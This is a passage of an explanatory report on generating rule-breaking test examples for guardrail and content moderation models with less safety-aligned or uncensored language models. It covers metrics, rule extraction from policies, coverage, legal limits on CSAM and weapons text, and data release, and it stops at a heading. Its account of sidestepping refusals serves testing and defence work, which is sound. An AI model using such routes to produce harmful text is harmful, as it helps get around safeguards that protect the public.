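# Using less safety-aligned language models to write policy-violating test examples for content moderation models

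## Why moderation tests need generated violations

A guardrail model is a machine-learning model that labels a text as allowed or not allowed. Companies use these models to block dangerous requests and answers in chatbots, and online platforms use them to check what users post. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) uses the term "content moderation model" only for the platform kind, but both kinds do the same task, so the names are nearly interchangeable. Testing a guardrail requires texts that break the rules, but real ones are rare and often private, and ordinary chat models often refuse to write them. Some test builders therefore give a written rule to a language model with weaker safety training and ask it for violations.

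### What a guardrail model judges

A moderation model may judge a social media post, a user's request to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply, or a whole conversation. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) introduced a Meta model that treats judging requests and judging replies as separate tasks, a split they believed to be new. In one of their illustrations, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant recommends theft. A tester who collected only requests would not learn whether the guardrail catches that reply. Some newer guardrails also judge an AI agent's actions. *guardscope* (2026) mentions one that extracts rules from policy documents and checks sequences of actions against them.

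Guardrails also differ in how they get their rules. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and is not given the policy, the document that sets out what is forbidden. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes the policy as input along with the text, so a video game forum, for example, can write its own rule about posts that discuss cheating. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a similar but smaller model. The operator writes a yes/no question in plain language, and the model returns a score for "yes". *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave that model an entire policy with a social media post, and counted the post as safe if every score was below 0.5.

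This flexibility makes testing harder, because an operator can now change the policy in an afternoon, and a test built for last month's policy may have no examples that cover the new rule.

### Why the test needs permitted texts too, and how to score it

A guardrail that blocks everything catches every violation but is useless. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that anyone assessing a guardrail should weigh the harm from what it wrongly excludes as well as from what it lets through. Users notice when filters block too much. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the Interconnects newsletter's *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called its cybersecurity and biology filters quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, even though Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95% of sessions never triggered a fallback to a weaker model.

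Where to draw the line between safe and unsafe text is partly a choice. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes two versions of one guardrail, a Defensive one that counts borderline "needs caution" texts as unsafe and a Permissive one that counts them as safe. The two might look identical on blatant violations. Their difference shows only on texts near the line, so a test needs such texts, including some that are permitted.

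Suppose a tester runs a guardrail on 100 forbidden and 100 permitted texts and gets these (invented) counts:

| | Guardrail flags it | Guardrail lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 forbidden texts | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) |
| 100 permitted texts | 10 false positives (FP) | 90 true negatives (TN) |

Four measures come out of the table.

- Recall is the share of forbidden texts that the guardrail flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 80/100 = 0.80.
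- The false positive rate is the share of permitted texts that it flags by mistake: FP / (FP + TN) = 10/100 = 0.10.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are forbidden: TP / (TP + FP) = 80/90 ≈ 0.89.
- F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.84.

Precision, and therefore F1, depends heavily on the share of texts that violate the policy. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts. If self-harm were the only forbidden subject, the guardrail from the table would flag 320 of the 400 real cases in a million such prompts, along with 99,960 harmless ones. Its precision would drop from 0.89 to about 0.003, even though its recall and false positive rate stayed the same. On a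 test set with no permitted texts, a guardrail that flags everything gets perfect recall, precision and F1.

### Where the forbidden texts used to come from

Text written by real users is the most realistic source of test examples, but it rarely contains the worst categories of violation. Markov and colleagues found hateful content involving threats in 0.017% of sampled prompts, so a tester would have to label about 590,000 randomly drawn prompts to find a hundred examples.

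OpenAI got around this by using its current classifier to select most of the texts for people to label next, choosing those with high or uncertain scores. This raised the share of hateful threats among the selected samples from 0.03% to 0.67%. The method is sensible for gathering training data, but it biases test data because violations that the classifier wrongly scores as clearly safe can enter only through the part of the sample that is still random. Testers most want to find these errors.

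Privacy and legal restrictions are the other obstacle. They prevented Markov and colleagues from sharing their test set of production traffic. Public datasets were a poor substitute because they leaned towards short texts from places like Wikipedia and Twitter. The production texts were usually much longer and often contained worked examples for the model to follow.

Test builders can also write the cases by hand. This gives them full control and lets them pair a permitted text with a forbidden one that looks just like it. XSTest, for example, has 250 safe prompts and 200 contrasting unsafe ones. But skilled writers are expensive, and the sets stay small. Of those Bassani and Sanchez list, SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts and StrongREJECT has 213.

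Expert labelling has the same limit. For Llama Guard, Meta's in-house red team (people who probe models for failures) labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, starting from prompts in an existing public collection. Only 89 of the prompts concerned suicide or self-harm. Inan and colleagues set aside a random quarter of the data for evaluation, which leaves about 22 of those prompts for testing, so one extra miss lowers recall by more than four percentage points.

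The third source is a pool of existing datasets. GuardBench was the large attempt at this in 2024. Bassani and Sanchez, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, looked at more than 100 safety datasets, kept 35, added five of their own and tested 13 models on the result. This gave researchers a common benchmark, where before they had each compared models on a handful of datasets. But pooling lost the harm categories, because the source datasets sorted harms differently or not at all, and no accepted scheme existed to map them onto. Bassani and Sanchez therefore reduced every label to "safe" or "unsafe".

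Of the 28 English prompt sets in GuardBench, 19 contain only unsafe prompts. A guardrail that flags everything would get the top score on each of those 19.

The deeper problem with pooled data is that an "unsafe" label alone is not tied to any written rule. Markov and colleagues note that a death threat counts as violence under their scheme but may be unobjectionable in fiction. Whether it is a violation depends on whose policy applies. In 2026, Mistral had to reconcile differences in categories, labels and annotation conventions across publicly available safety datasets before it could train on them. Pooled general safety data is also of little use for testing the game forum's rule about cheating.

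The old sets are still in use. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) tested a new guardrail on eight benchmarks, including XSTest, HarmBench and BeaverTails, all from 2023 or 2024. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on the moderation set it had released in 2022, and had to adapt one of its current policies to account for changes since then, even though the policy is supposed to determine the test.

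### The first machine-written examples

Markov and colleagues had already used GPT-3 to write missing texts in 2022, mainly for training. They could find few public texts on self-harm or extremely graphic violence, so they filled templates with random details, had GPT-3 write from them, and labelled the results to make a starting dataset. The test set that OpenAI released also combines web text with model-generated data, according to a footnote. GuardBench lists it as human-written, an example of how easily the origin of a text gets lost once datasets are pooled.

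Two of their results matter for anyone who wants to do the same for a test. In one experiment, they started with a classifier trained on public data and added 69,000 curated synthetic examples. Its score for hateful content on production traffic rose from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. Its self-harm score rose only from 0.063 to 0.086, then reached 0.621 after they added 60,000 labelled production texts. The synthetic examples clearly did not replace production text for self-harm, but this is weaker evidence against synthetic text than it looks, because the curated examples seem to have targeted mostly hate speech.

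The team also generated a batch of texts twice the size of its labelled training set, and labelled each text as a violation if the prompt had asked for one. Adding this batch to the training data made the classifier worse, and the team suspected that noisy labels were the cause. Label noise in a test set also distorts the score. If a tenth of the texts labelled as violations break no rule, a guardrail that classifies every text correctly will have a measured recall of 0.90.

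*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) went much further with the same model, using GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign. In collected hate speech, which tends to be crude, mentions of minorities tend to come with abuse, so classifiers learn to react to the mention. ToxiGen corrects for both problems by balancing toxic and benign statements about each group and by largely avoiding crude language, with no slurs or profanity in 98.2% of the statements. Human annotators labelled 94.5% of the toxic examples they checked as hate speech, and about 90% of a sample of 792 statements could pass for human writing.

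So by 2022 language models could write many subtle, believable violations, at least as single sentences of hate speech. ToxiGen prompted GPT-3 with examples of the desired kind of sentence rather than with a written rule, and GPT-3 produced more like them. This method works when someone already has a few dozen good examples, but a tester with a new policy has none yet.

### Refusal, and the models that refuse less

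GPT-3 was a pretrained model, which had learned to continue text from a huge collection of writing. The chat models most people use today have had further training. Safety alignment is the part of that training meant to keep a model's behaviour within limits its developer considers safe, and its most visible effect is that the model refuses some requests. This is a nuisance for test builders, because the request "write a post that breaks this rule" looks much like the requests that safety training teaches a model to refuse.

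Testers can easily spot and discard refusals. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes how GPT-5, released in 2025, was trained to give as much help as it safely can instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. OpenAI found that when the model did produce something unsafe, it was less severe than what a refusal-trained model produced. This is good for the public, but it probably means that testers will get softened texts, which can go unnoticed and be labeled as violations when they aren't.

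This explains the interest in less safety-aligned models, meaning any that refuse harmful requests less often than the usual public chat models. The term covers quite different kinds of model. The oldest kind is pretrained models without chat training, which still refuse some requests. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 write-up, reports that they refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. Helpful-only models are internal versions that a developer trains to follow instructions but not to refuse, often to measure dangerous abilities that refusals would hide. Outsiders rarely get access to them.

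Uncensored models are models that anyone can download and that someone has altered or trained so that they rarely refuse requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. A few test builders go further and use a model fine-tuned to write violations.

There is no sharp line between less safety-aligned models and ordinary chat models. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that refusal varies widely among officially released chat models, and that one of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. A tester may therefore be able to generate violations with an ordinary chat model.

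GuardBench contains early examples written by a less safety-aligned model. Its 35 older datasets included many unanswered unsafe questions, so Bassani and Sanchez had a public uncensored model write about 22,000 safe and unsafe replies. They checked a sample by hand and found the model "surprisingly good" at producing the replies they asked for. But because the questions came from the older datasets, the replies weren't tied to any particular rule either.

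*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses rule-conditioned generation with "less safety-aligned or uncensored" models, a method that starts from a policy rule. The general method has five steps. First, the test builder chooses one rule from a policy, narrow enough for a single text to break it or comply with it. Second, the generator, the language model that writes the examples, receives that rule and produces texts that break it. Third, the builder asks for violations that vary in how harmful they are and how hard they are to recognise. Fourth, each violation is paired with a permitted text on the same topic to test for false alarms. Finally, people or other models check that the forbidden texts break the rule and the permitted ones comply with it.

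## Turning a policy into rules that can be tested

A policy mixes its prohibitions with definitions, exceptions, advice and links to other pages, so someone has to work out the individual rules before a generator can write a violation of a single one. Kang and colleagues used language models for most of this work and published enough detail for readers to follow each step.

### From policy text to a list of rules

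The first step was to collect over 150 policies in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. A software agent searched for the policy pages, worked through each document from its table of contents and followed links to further sections. Of the policies collected, 97 came from six social media platforms.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then extracted the rules in two passes. In the first pass, it listed each explicit prohibition on its own line, keeping close to the original meaning. In the second, it split compound rules, merged rules that meant the same thing, grouped the results into risk categories and tidied the wording.

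A hypothetical gardening forum has the rule "Do not advertise plants for sale or ask other members for their home address, except in the Marketplace section." Another page of its policy includes "No posts offering seeds or plants for money." The first pass lists both sentences. The second pass splits the first sentence into a rule about advertising and a rule about addresses, then merges the advertising rule with the sentence about seeds. This gives "Do not offer plants or seeds for sale", in a category such as Commercial Posts, and "Do not ask members for their home address", under Privacy. Both new rules omit the Marketplace exception. A generator can now write ten posts that ask for an address, and if the guardrail misses eight of them, the tester knows which rule it fails to enforce.

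Working from single rules also seems to make the generated requests match the policy slightly more often. In *Inverting the Shield*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split policies into single prohibitions, turned each one into a logical formula and generated requests from the formulas. Of these requests, 92.9% matched the policy's prohibitions, compared with 88.9% when a model worked from the raw policy text. The main benefit of using single rules is that testers can trace a failure back to its rule.

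Kang and colleagues report over 1,000 rules and over 400 categories, though their counts for the eight domains add up to 3,061 rules in 504 categories. They use "rule" loosely. In cybersecurity, 631 of the rules are attack techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods. Another 204 rules come from pairing 12 settings, such as hiring and credit, with 17 attributes, such as age and religion.

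For the finance and law rules, a model instead read each document two pages at a time and looked for places where someone could ask a chatbot for help with misconduct, such as insider trading or forging evidence. It wrote a rule against each such request, skipping ordinary compliance duties and anything a text-only model couldn't do. This filter is sensible, but the finance documents are mostly reports about AI and regulation. Of the 706 finance rules, 300 came from one annual report by FINRA, which oversees American brokers. The model probably inferred many of these from risks the report describes, and nobody had written them down as prohibitions before.

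### Questionnaires and court cases

Kang and colleagues added a second way to create test cases for the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. They used an online compliance checker that asks companies questions about their AI system and tells them how the law classifies it. The team collected over 20,000 paths through this questionnaire, roughly 4,000 of which ended in "prohibited". A model then received all the answers from one such path and wrote a user's request for help with a system that matched them.

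A path keeps conditions that a one-line rule would lose, such as whether the system is going on the European market. But many of the 4,000 paths presumably differ only in answers that don't affect the verdict, so the number of distinct violations is likely much smaller.

For the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the team used court cases from an existing collection. The model assigned each case to one of 16 categories. It wrote forbidden requests from cases where someone had broken the law and permitted requests from cases where the conduct was lawful. A court's decision is a firmer basis for a label than a model's reading of a policy. But the court ruled on what an organisation did, and the test example is a new chatbot request that only draws on the case, so someone still has to check that the request asks for a violation.

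### Other ways to divide the ground

People did this extraction by hand before models did. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a scheme that sorts the risks in 8 government regulations and 16 company policies into four levels, from 4 broad areas down to 314 specific risks. It then checked three existing benchmarks against the 45 categories on the third level, which revealed whole subjects that benchmark builders had overlooked. The broadest benchmark covered 32 categories and HarmBench covered 12. None of the three covered automated decision-making, such as deciding who gets a loan, although regulators in the EU, the US and China all address it.

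*SAGE-RT* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) started from an existing list of harms instead of a policy. A model broke the list's 6 categories and 32 subcategories into about 320 narrower topics. This is quick, and it splits up vague "other" subcategories where specific harms can be overlooked. But like the labels in pooled datasets, the topics aren't tied to any operator's written rules.

A third approach is to write the policy specially for the purpose. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guardrail from Astroware AI, whose developers wrote a "constitution" of 46 files before generating any examples. Of these, 29 cover forbidden subjects and 17 cover harmless ones. The files divide into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories, and the developers generate and count examples by subcategory. Each harmful subcategory lists the legitimate subjects that people or models could most easily confuse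 with it, such as the work of fire investigators for arson. These lists later help the developers write permitted examples near the boundary.

The developers built this dataset mainly to train their guardrail. Only 10,451 of its roughly 1.26 million records are for testing, or about 3.6 per subcategory. The test records also can't reveal a harm that the constitution leaves out, because the training data leaves it out too.

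### Coverage as a grid

Coverage is easiest to picture as a grid in which each cell is one combination of rule, format, severity and language. One cell might be mild requests for a home address in a Polish conversation. A test covers a cell if it has enough valid examples of that combination.

The cells multiply quickly. Suppose a tester has 1,000 rules, three formats (statement, request and conversation), three levels of severity and ten languages:

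1,000 × 3 × 3 × 10 = 90,000 cells

A set of 100,000 examples gives about one per cell. If half are permitted texts, that leaves roughly one violation for every two cells.

The number of examples needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. If a guardrail actually catches 80% of violations of some kind, an estimate from ten examples will typically be off by about 13 percentage points, and an estimate from a hundred will be off by about 4. A hundred violations in each of the 90,000 cells would be nine million texts, and each would need a correct label.

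A tester can avoid this by not requiring every cell to be full. With 100 violations per rule, spread evenly over the formats, severities and languages, the set has 100,000 violations. Each rule then has 100 examples and each language has 10,000, so the tester can compare rules with each other and languages with each other. But the tester can't reliably detect that a moderation model fails on one rule only in Polish, because each rule has just ten Polish examples.

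Examples are also spread thinly in published datasets. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes dividing each subcategory by kind of request, amount of detail and form of text. With three options for each, one subcategory becomes 27 combinations, and 2,940 subcategories become 79,380, before any translation. The developers count the examples in each combination, generate more where there are too few, and leave out some combinations for sensitive subjects. Even so, their 779,141 translated records in 46 languages average fewer than six for each subcategory in each language.

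Multiplication can also make a dataset look broader than it is. Kumar and colleagues calculate the number of source texts by multiplying four formats, 32 subcategories, ten topics per subcategory and five samples, which makes 6,400. They then drew nine kinds of request from each text, which gives 57,600 prompts in a single round, somewhat more than the 51,000 they report. The extra prompts add variety, but most of the growth comes from rewriting the same 320 topics.

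The examples may also be spread unevenly across rules. In the cybersecurity part of Kang and colleagues' dataset, 14 types of malware have an average of 165 examples each, while the 631 attack techniques have about six each. So 2% of the rules account for 28% of the examples. This matters because guardrail scores differ a lot between categories.

A claim of full coverage therefore needs to define coverage. Lu and colleagues report 100% coverage of policy clauses, meaning that every rule has at least one request that violates it. This usefully checks that no extracted rule was left out, but one example can only give a recall of 0 or 1 for its rule.

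### What goes wrong in the extraction

All of these counts depend on the rules being right. In the gardening forum, a member might offer home-grown tomato seedlings in the Marketplace section. The post violates the shortened rule, "Do not offer plants or seeds for sale", which leaves out the Marketplace exception. A guardrail given the full policy and the post's location will correctly allow it, but the test will count this as a miss. Whoever splits the rule also has to guess whether the exception covers asking for addresses. Perhaps it does, since buyers have to collect their plants somewhere, but the original sentence doesn't settle it.

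*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) reports many such errors from using models to turn laws and standards into rules. Recurring failures involved dropped or softened qualifiers, nested exceptions, and conditions stated outside the extracted passage. The models produced incomplete rules when they read one sentence at a time, and they did best with whole paragraphs. Merging duplicate rules lowered the share of relevant passages with at least one matching rule from 94% to 89% with GPT-5-mini, but raised it by about one percentage point with GPT-4o-mini.

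Automatic checks catch only some of the errors in the rules. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the faulty rules that passed the check had lost a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording, so a person skimming them would probably miss the errors too. Lu and colleagues had a model judge their logical formulas, and it rated 92% of them as correct. They argue that filtering out badly formed or contradictory formulas effectively eliminates the impact of the remaining errors. This seems too optimistic, since a rule that has lost its exception can still be well formed and consistent.

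A better remedy is to keep the exception attached to the rule. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format from IBM with two lists for each risk, one of what a chatbot's reply cannot contain and one of what it may contain. A generator that receives both lists at least has the information to avoid writing a permitted text by mistake. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests guardrails on whole policies, pairing 1,000 conversations with 3,000 policies of about 20 rules each. This can test rules that modify each other, which a set of isolated rules can't do.

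Some accurately extracted rules can't be tested because no text can break them. Kang and colleagues extracted categories that include Instagram's rules on memorialising the accounts of people who have died and Reddit's rule on age and eligibility. A person breaks an age rule by opening an account too young, whatever they later post. A generator asked for a "violation" will presumably write a post that mentions breaking the rule, but the rule doesn't determine whether a guardrail should flag that post.

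Formal regulations have far more rules that can't be checked from a system's inputs and outputs, which are all a guardrail has access to. Datla and colleagues extracted 427 distinct rules and found that about 59% were testable in some way, but only 50 could be checked from inputs and outputs. Of those, 31 came from the American health privacy rule HIPAA. Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, which set requirements for high-risk systems, produced 51 rules, none of which could be checked this way. A test builder should remove such rules before generating examples, or they will count towards coverage without testing the guardrail.

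Models also invent rules, though it is hard to say how often. The closest evidence comes from tests on court judgments. In *ChatGPT Unveils Its Limits* (2025), ChatGPT extracted 161 legal principles from 60 judgments, and the researchers classed 29 as hallucinations, including cases where a changed word altered the meaning. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), an expert found that only 4 of the 78 issues the model extracted were absent from the judgment. But the model recovered only 70% to 82% of the issues the experts had found, partly because the researchers had asked it for just one or two main issues.

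Missed rules are probably a bigger problem for testers than invented ones. A tester can catch an invented rule by comparing it with its source, but a missed rule produces no examples or failures that would prompt anyone to look for it. In Datla and colleagues' study, models found a rule in only 55% of the EU AI Act passages that human reviewers had marked as containing rules, compared with 71% to 76% for the other three documents in that comparison. *ComplianceNLP* (2026) examined 40 cases that a compliance system had missed. In 35% the duty was only implied, and in 29% a reader had to follow three or more cross-references to find it. Long cross-references are especially easy to miss when a model reads two pages at a time, as Kang and colleagues' models did for finance and law.

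Extracting rules by hand is slower but can be practical. Datla and colleagues estimate that an experienced person needs five to eight minutes per rule. At that rate, 3,061 rules would take 255 to 408 hours, but an operator whose policy has 50 rules could finish in a day.

Even perfect extraction only covers the policies that someone chose to collect. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that most of theirs come from Western institutions and global platforms, and that their dataset lacks risks specific to other regions and cultures. Translation doesn't fix this, because a test in 46 languages can still apply the same rules in all of them. Some test builders have used Chinese rules. Zeng and colleagues included Chinese regulations in 2024, and Lu and colleagues used four Chinese regulatory documents. For three of those four, the model judge rated between 78% and 100% of the formulas as correct.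 A tester who wants to cover another country's rules can therefore at least start from that country's own documents, provided that someone who knows them checks the result.

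## What may not be generated, and how the rest is handled

Testers shouldn't ask a generator to break certain rules, even ones that are clear and easy to test in principle, because the resulting text would be illegal or dangerous. One of the social media rules that Kang and colleagues extracted forbids posting, soliciting, sharing or linking to child sexual abuse material, including fictional and AI-generated depictions. A pipeline that works through a list of rules will try to generate violations of this one unless someone removes it first. Filtering the output may be too late, since making or possessing the material can itself be an offence.

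### Child sexual abuse material

American law on child sexual abuse material mainly covers images. Orrick's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2024), a law firm's guide for companies, defines it as any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. The child doesn't have to be real. The Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual material in 2002, and Congress then passed a law covering obscene computer-generated images and drawings, according to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, concludes that the First Amendment protects some but not all AI-generated material.

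These laws don't seem to cover written test examples, which contain no visual depictions, but general obscenity law does apply to writing. In Kaplan v. California (1973), the Supreme Court held that a book without pictures can be obscene. Courts decide whether a text is obscene by judging it as a whole, and a tester can't predict those decisions for thousands of generated texts.

British law has an offence aimed more directly at text. Since 2015 it has been illegal to possess a "paedophile manual", which the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes as an item, such as a document, that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually. A chatbot reply that gives such advice would presumably count, so a tester could be prosecuted just for keeping it and would have to prove a legitimate reason. A story that gives no advice could still fall under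 the separate offences of publishing an obscene article or sending an indecent message over a public network, neither of which requires an image.

These laws also hinder safety testing. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, which describes changes to a crime bill, Home Office minister Hanson (2025) acknowledged that the law either blocked companies from testing whether an AI could produce abuse images or exposed them to significant legal risk if they tried. The government proposed a legal defence for authorised testers, and Hanson's amendments widened an earlier version to cover other material, including advice on grooming techniques, which is usually text. The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

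The provision is now part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) and came into force on 29 June 2026, but it doesn't protect anyone until the Secretary of State creates the defence through regulations, which Parliament has to approve. The defence then covers only people the Secretary of State has authorised. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that authorisations may come with conditions and fees, that ministers may withdraw them, and that testers who break the conditions may face fines.

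Even with regulations in place, the defence may not cover tests of a moderation model. The Act defines the permitted activity as testing whether a technology can be used to create prohibited material, or was made or adapted for that purpose. A test of a chatbot together with its guardrail could qualify, because the chatbot may produce the material if the guardrail fails. But a platform's moderation model only labels what people post, so generating illegal text to test it would seem to fall outside the definition.

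Stanford researchers recommend that the US Congress provide a similar protection by letting companies test their generative models without fear of prosecution, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. In an opinion piece summarised by Newser, Pfefferkorn compares the situation to that of cybersecurity researchers, whom the Justice Department protected only in 2022, after major hacks by Russian adversaries.

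### Help with weapons and attacks

The main problem with test examples about weapons is that the text itself could help an attacker. The risk depends a lot on whether the guardrail classifies requests or replies. A request for instructions on making a weapon usually contains nothing dangerous, so a tester can generate many of them at little risk, but a convincing reply might contain instructions that work.

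Severity scales make the problem worse. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) presents a moderation model and a test set of 988 chatbot replies graded on four levels of harm. The top level of the weapons category includes detailed instructions for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, so a tester who wanted to cover the whole scale would have to produce some of these.

Incorrect instructions might test a guardrail just as well, since it probably recognises the subject and form of the text without checking the chemistry. But an expert would have to confirm that the instructions are wrong, and the expert's notes on the errors would be hazardous too.

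The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. The British testing defence doesn't cover this offence, because all the offences on its list concern sexual, obscene or indecent material.

### Leaving it out, or using a substitute

The simplest solution is to leave the category out, much as HaloGuard's developers did with some combinations for sensitive subjects. Including only a few examples, as other datasets do, is not much better. Baracaldo and colleagues mention an open dataset with fewer than ten child safety samples, too few for a useful estimate of recall.

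Leaving a category out is fine if the tester reports the omission. Otherwise, a reader who sees an overall recall of 0.90 may assume it covers the worst material. A category can also go missing by accident. Baracaldo and colleagues found that open models couldn't easily write malicious samples for some risks, and that an earlier version of their pipeline, which didn't use a policy, produced safe samples instead without warning.

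A second option is to use a stand-in, a text that breaks the rule but contains nothing usable. The tester can use a request in place of a reply, or keep the form of a reply but leave out the details that would make it work. For example, a post that asks for abuse material depicts nothing but would still break the rule that Kang and colleagues extracted. A lawyer should still review the plan before anyone generates such posts. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from an industry group, recommends that tests reflect how bad actors behave while staying within the law. With abuse material, the tester often has to give up some realism to stay within the law.

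BingoGuard's results give a rough idea of how misleading a stand-in can be. The second level of its weapons scale includes general instructions that nobody could act on, which makes it a natural substitute for the fourth. Across all subjects, the seven moderation models that Yin and colleagues compared caught 40% to 75% of second-level replies and 66% to 97% of fourth-level replies, with a gap of 21 to 34 percentage points for each model. Testing with the milder replies would therefore probably underestimate how well a guardrail catches the worst ones. It seems better to keep the tone, format and apparent detail of a dangerous reply and remove only the facts that make it useful. Even this could mislead if the guardrail relies on the specific terms that the tester removed.

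The third option is for an authorised body to hold the material, run the guardrail on it and report only the scores. Such a body could also run the guardrail on the stand-ins and publish the difference in scores, so that others can judge how far to trust the stand-ins. The drawback is that the guardrail's developer can't read the texts the guardrail missed or check whether the labels are right.

### The people who read the examples

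Even when the examples are legal and not especially dangerous, people have to read at least some of them to check the labels. For example, if three people each spend 30 seconds on every one of 100,000 violating examples, they need 2,500 hours in total.

For *PAM*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2025) had three people rate each of several hundred to over a thousand chatbot exchanges for compliance with one of four policies. They paid annotators by the hour, at or above local wages, so that nobody lost money by taking longer over a difficult case. They explained the work beforehand, obtained consent, and screened the prompts to keep out gratuitously harmful content.

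Screening was relatively easy for them because their policies covered content for children under 13, respect for vegan diets, cultural alignment and limits on medical advice. In a test of threats or graphic violence, the same screening would remove many of the examples that the test needs. People would also check the labels mostly on the milder texts, and the tester would have to trust a model's labels on the rest.

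Yin and colleagues needed people to read worse material. Their annotators checked replies that models had rewritten to fit each severity level, and kept 1,733 that matched. Six people later labelled 200 of the test samples independently. The ethics statement covers the data's release and the model's limits, but not the annotators' pay or wellbeing. Other test builders therefore can't learn from the arrangements, though the omission doesn't mean the annotators were treated badly.

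The work may also fall to people with little power to refuse it. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* criticizes AI companies for often outsourcing what they call red teaming to contractors in developing countries. A company could do this and still report that its own staff saw almost nothing harmful.

### Licences and terms of use

A generator's licence or terms of use can restrict both what people ask it to write and what they do with the output. A company that offers a model online can close a user's account for breaking its terms, or take legal action. A tester who asks such a model for hundreds of policy-violating examples may lose access, even if the purpose is to improve safety. A downloaded model has no account to close, but it still has a licence, which usually also applies to uncensored copies of the model.

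Baracaldo and colleagues warn that many model licences prohibit using a model's outputs to train other models. Their pipeline generates data for both training and testing, so they say it must use suitably licensed models. Their example configuration uses Mixtral, which Mistral released under Apache 2.0, a licence without this restriction.

A private test set may not run into this problem, since testing a model isn't training it. But once a tester publishes the set, other people are likely to train on it. Test builders who reuse existing texts also have to check the terms of each source. Yin and colleagues took harmful requests from seven public datasets, each of which could have its own terms.

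### Open, gated or withheld

Test builders differ in what they release. Fatehkia and colleagues published their annotated datasets openly, and Kang and colleagues posted theirs on Hugging Face. Yin and colleagues planned to release their moderation model to everyone but share the training and test data only with authorised researchers who follow strict ethical guidelines. They withheld the models that wrote the harmful replies and the leftover examples used to train those models, and they removed extremely harmful content from the paper.

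The best argument for releasing the data openly is that other people can find the mistakes. If extraction dropped an exception from a rule, a reader can notice only by comparing the examples with the original policy. Open data also lets developers test a new guardrail on the same texts as older ones. And it saves work, as when Fatehkia and colleagues added 50,000 examples from public safety datasets to the training data for their own safety filter.

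Open release also spreads harmful text, and developers may train on the test, which inflates their scores. Someone could use a collection of harmful replies to weaken another model's safety training, which is probably why Yin and colleagues withheld their leftover examples. But the replies in their test set came from the same pool, so the protection depends on how carefully they choose who gets access to the test set, and on nobody passing on a copy.

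For most categories, publishing the text probably does little harm, because anyone can already download one of the thousands of uncensored models that 10a Labs counted and generate insults or threats. This argument is much weaker for weapons instructions. A model may produce a mixture of correct and incorrect steps, and an attacker may not be able to tell them apart. If experts have checked the examples and labelled the ones that would work, an attacker could use those labels to identify working instructions.

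It therefore makes sense to decide what to release category by category. A test builder can publish the rules, the permitted texts and most ordinary violations, because outside checking of these is useful and publishing them adds little danger. Replies with real operational detail should stay with whoever runs the test. The builder can also keep back a random share of the ordinary violations, so that part of the test remains unseen after the rest ends up in training data.

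## Choosing the model that writes the violations

An ordinary chat model writes well, but its safety training makes it less suited to writing violations. It may refuse, soften what it writes, or add a warning that no real rule-breaker would include. Hui, Guo and colleagues (2024) give an example in *ToxiLab* from a model that was supposed to produce toxic text: "Sir, I would like to insult you, but I must remain polite."

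Baracaldo and colleagues warn that if a tester simply asks a model for "unsafe" examples, the results reflect that model's own safety training and not the policy. For example, a model asked to break the gardening forum's rule about home addresses might write a post that breaks no rule, such as one asking which region members live in.

Their pipeline tries to prevent this by running each generated request through IBM's own guardrail, Granite Guardian, and keeping only those it rates unsafe. For risks that the generator handled poorly, they also gave it more sample requests to imitate. The filter removes many harmless texts, but it also removes any violation that Granite Guardian misses. A tester who measured Granite Guardian on the same set would find almost perfect recall, because it had already flagged every text.

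### Which models will write violations

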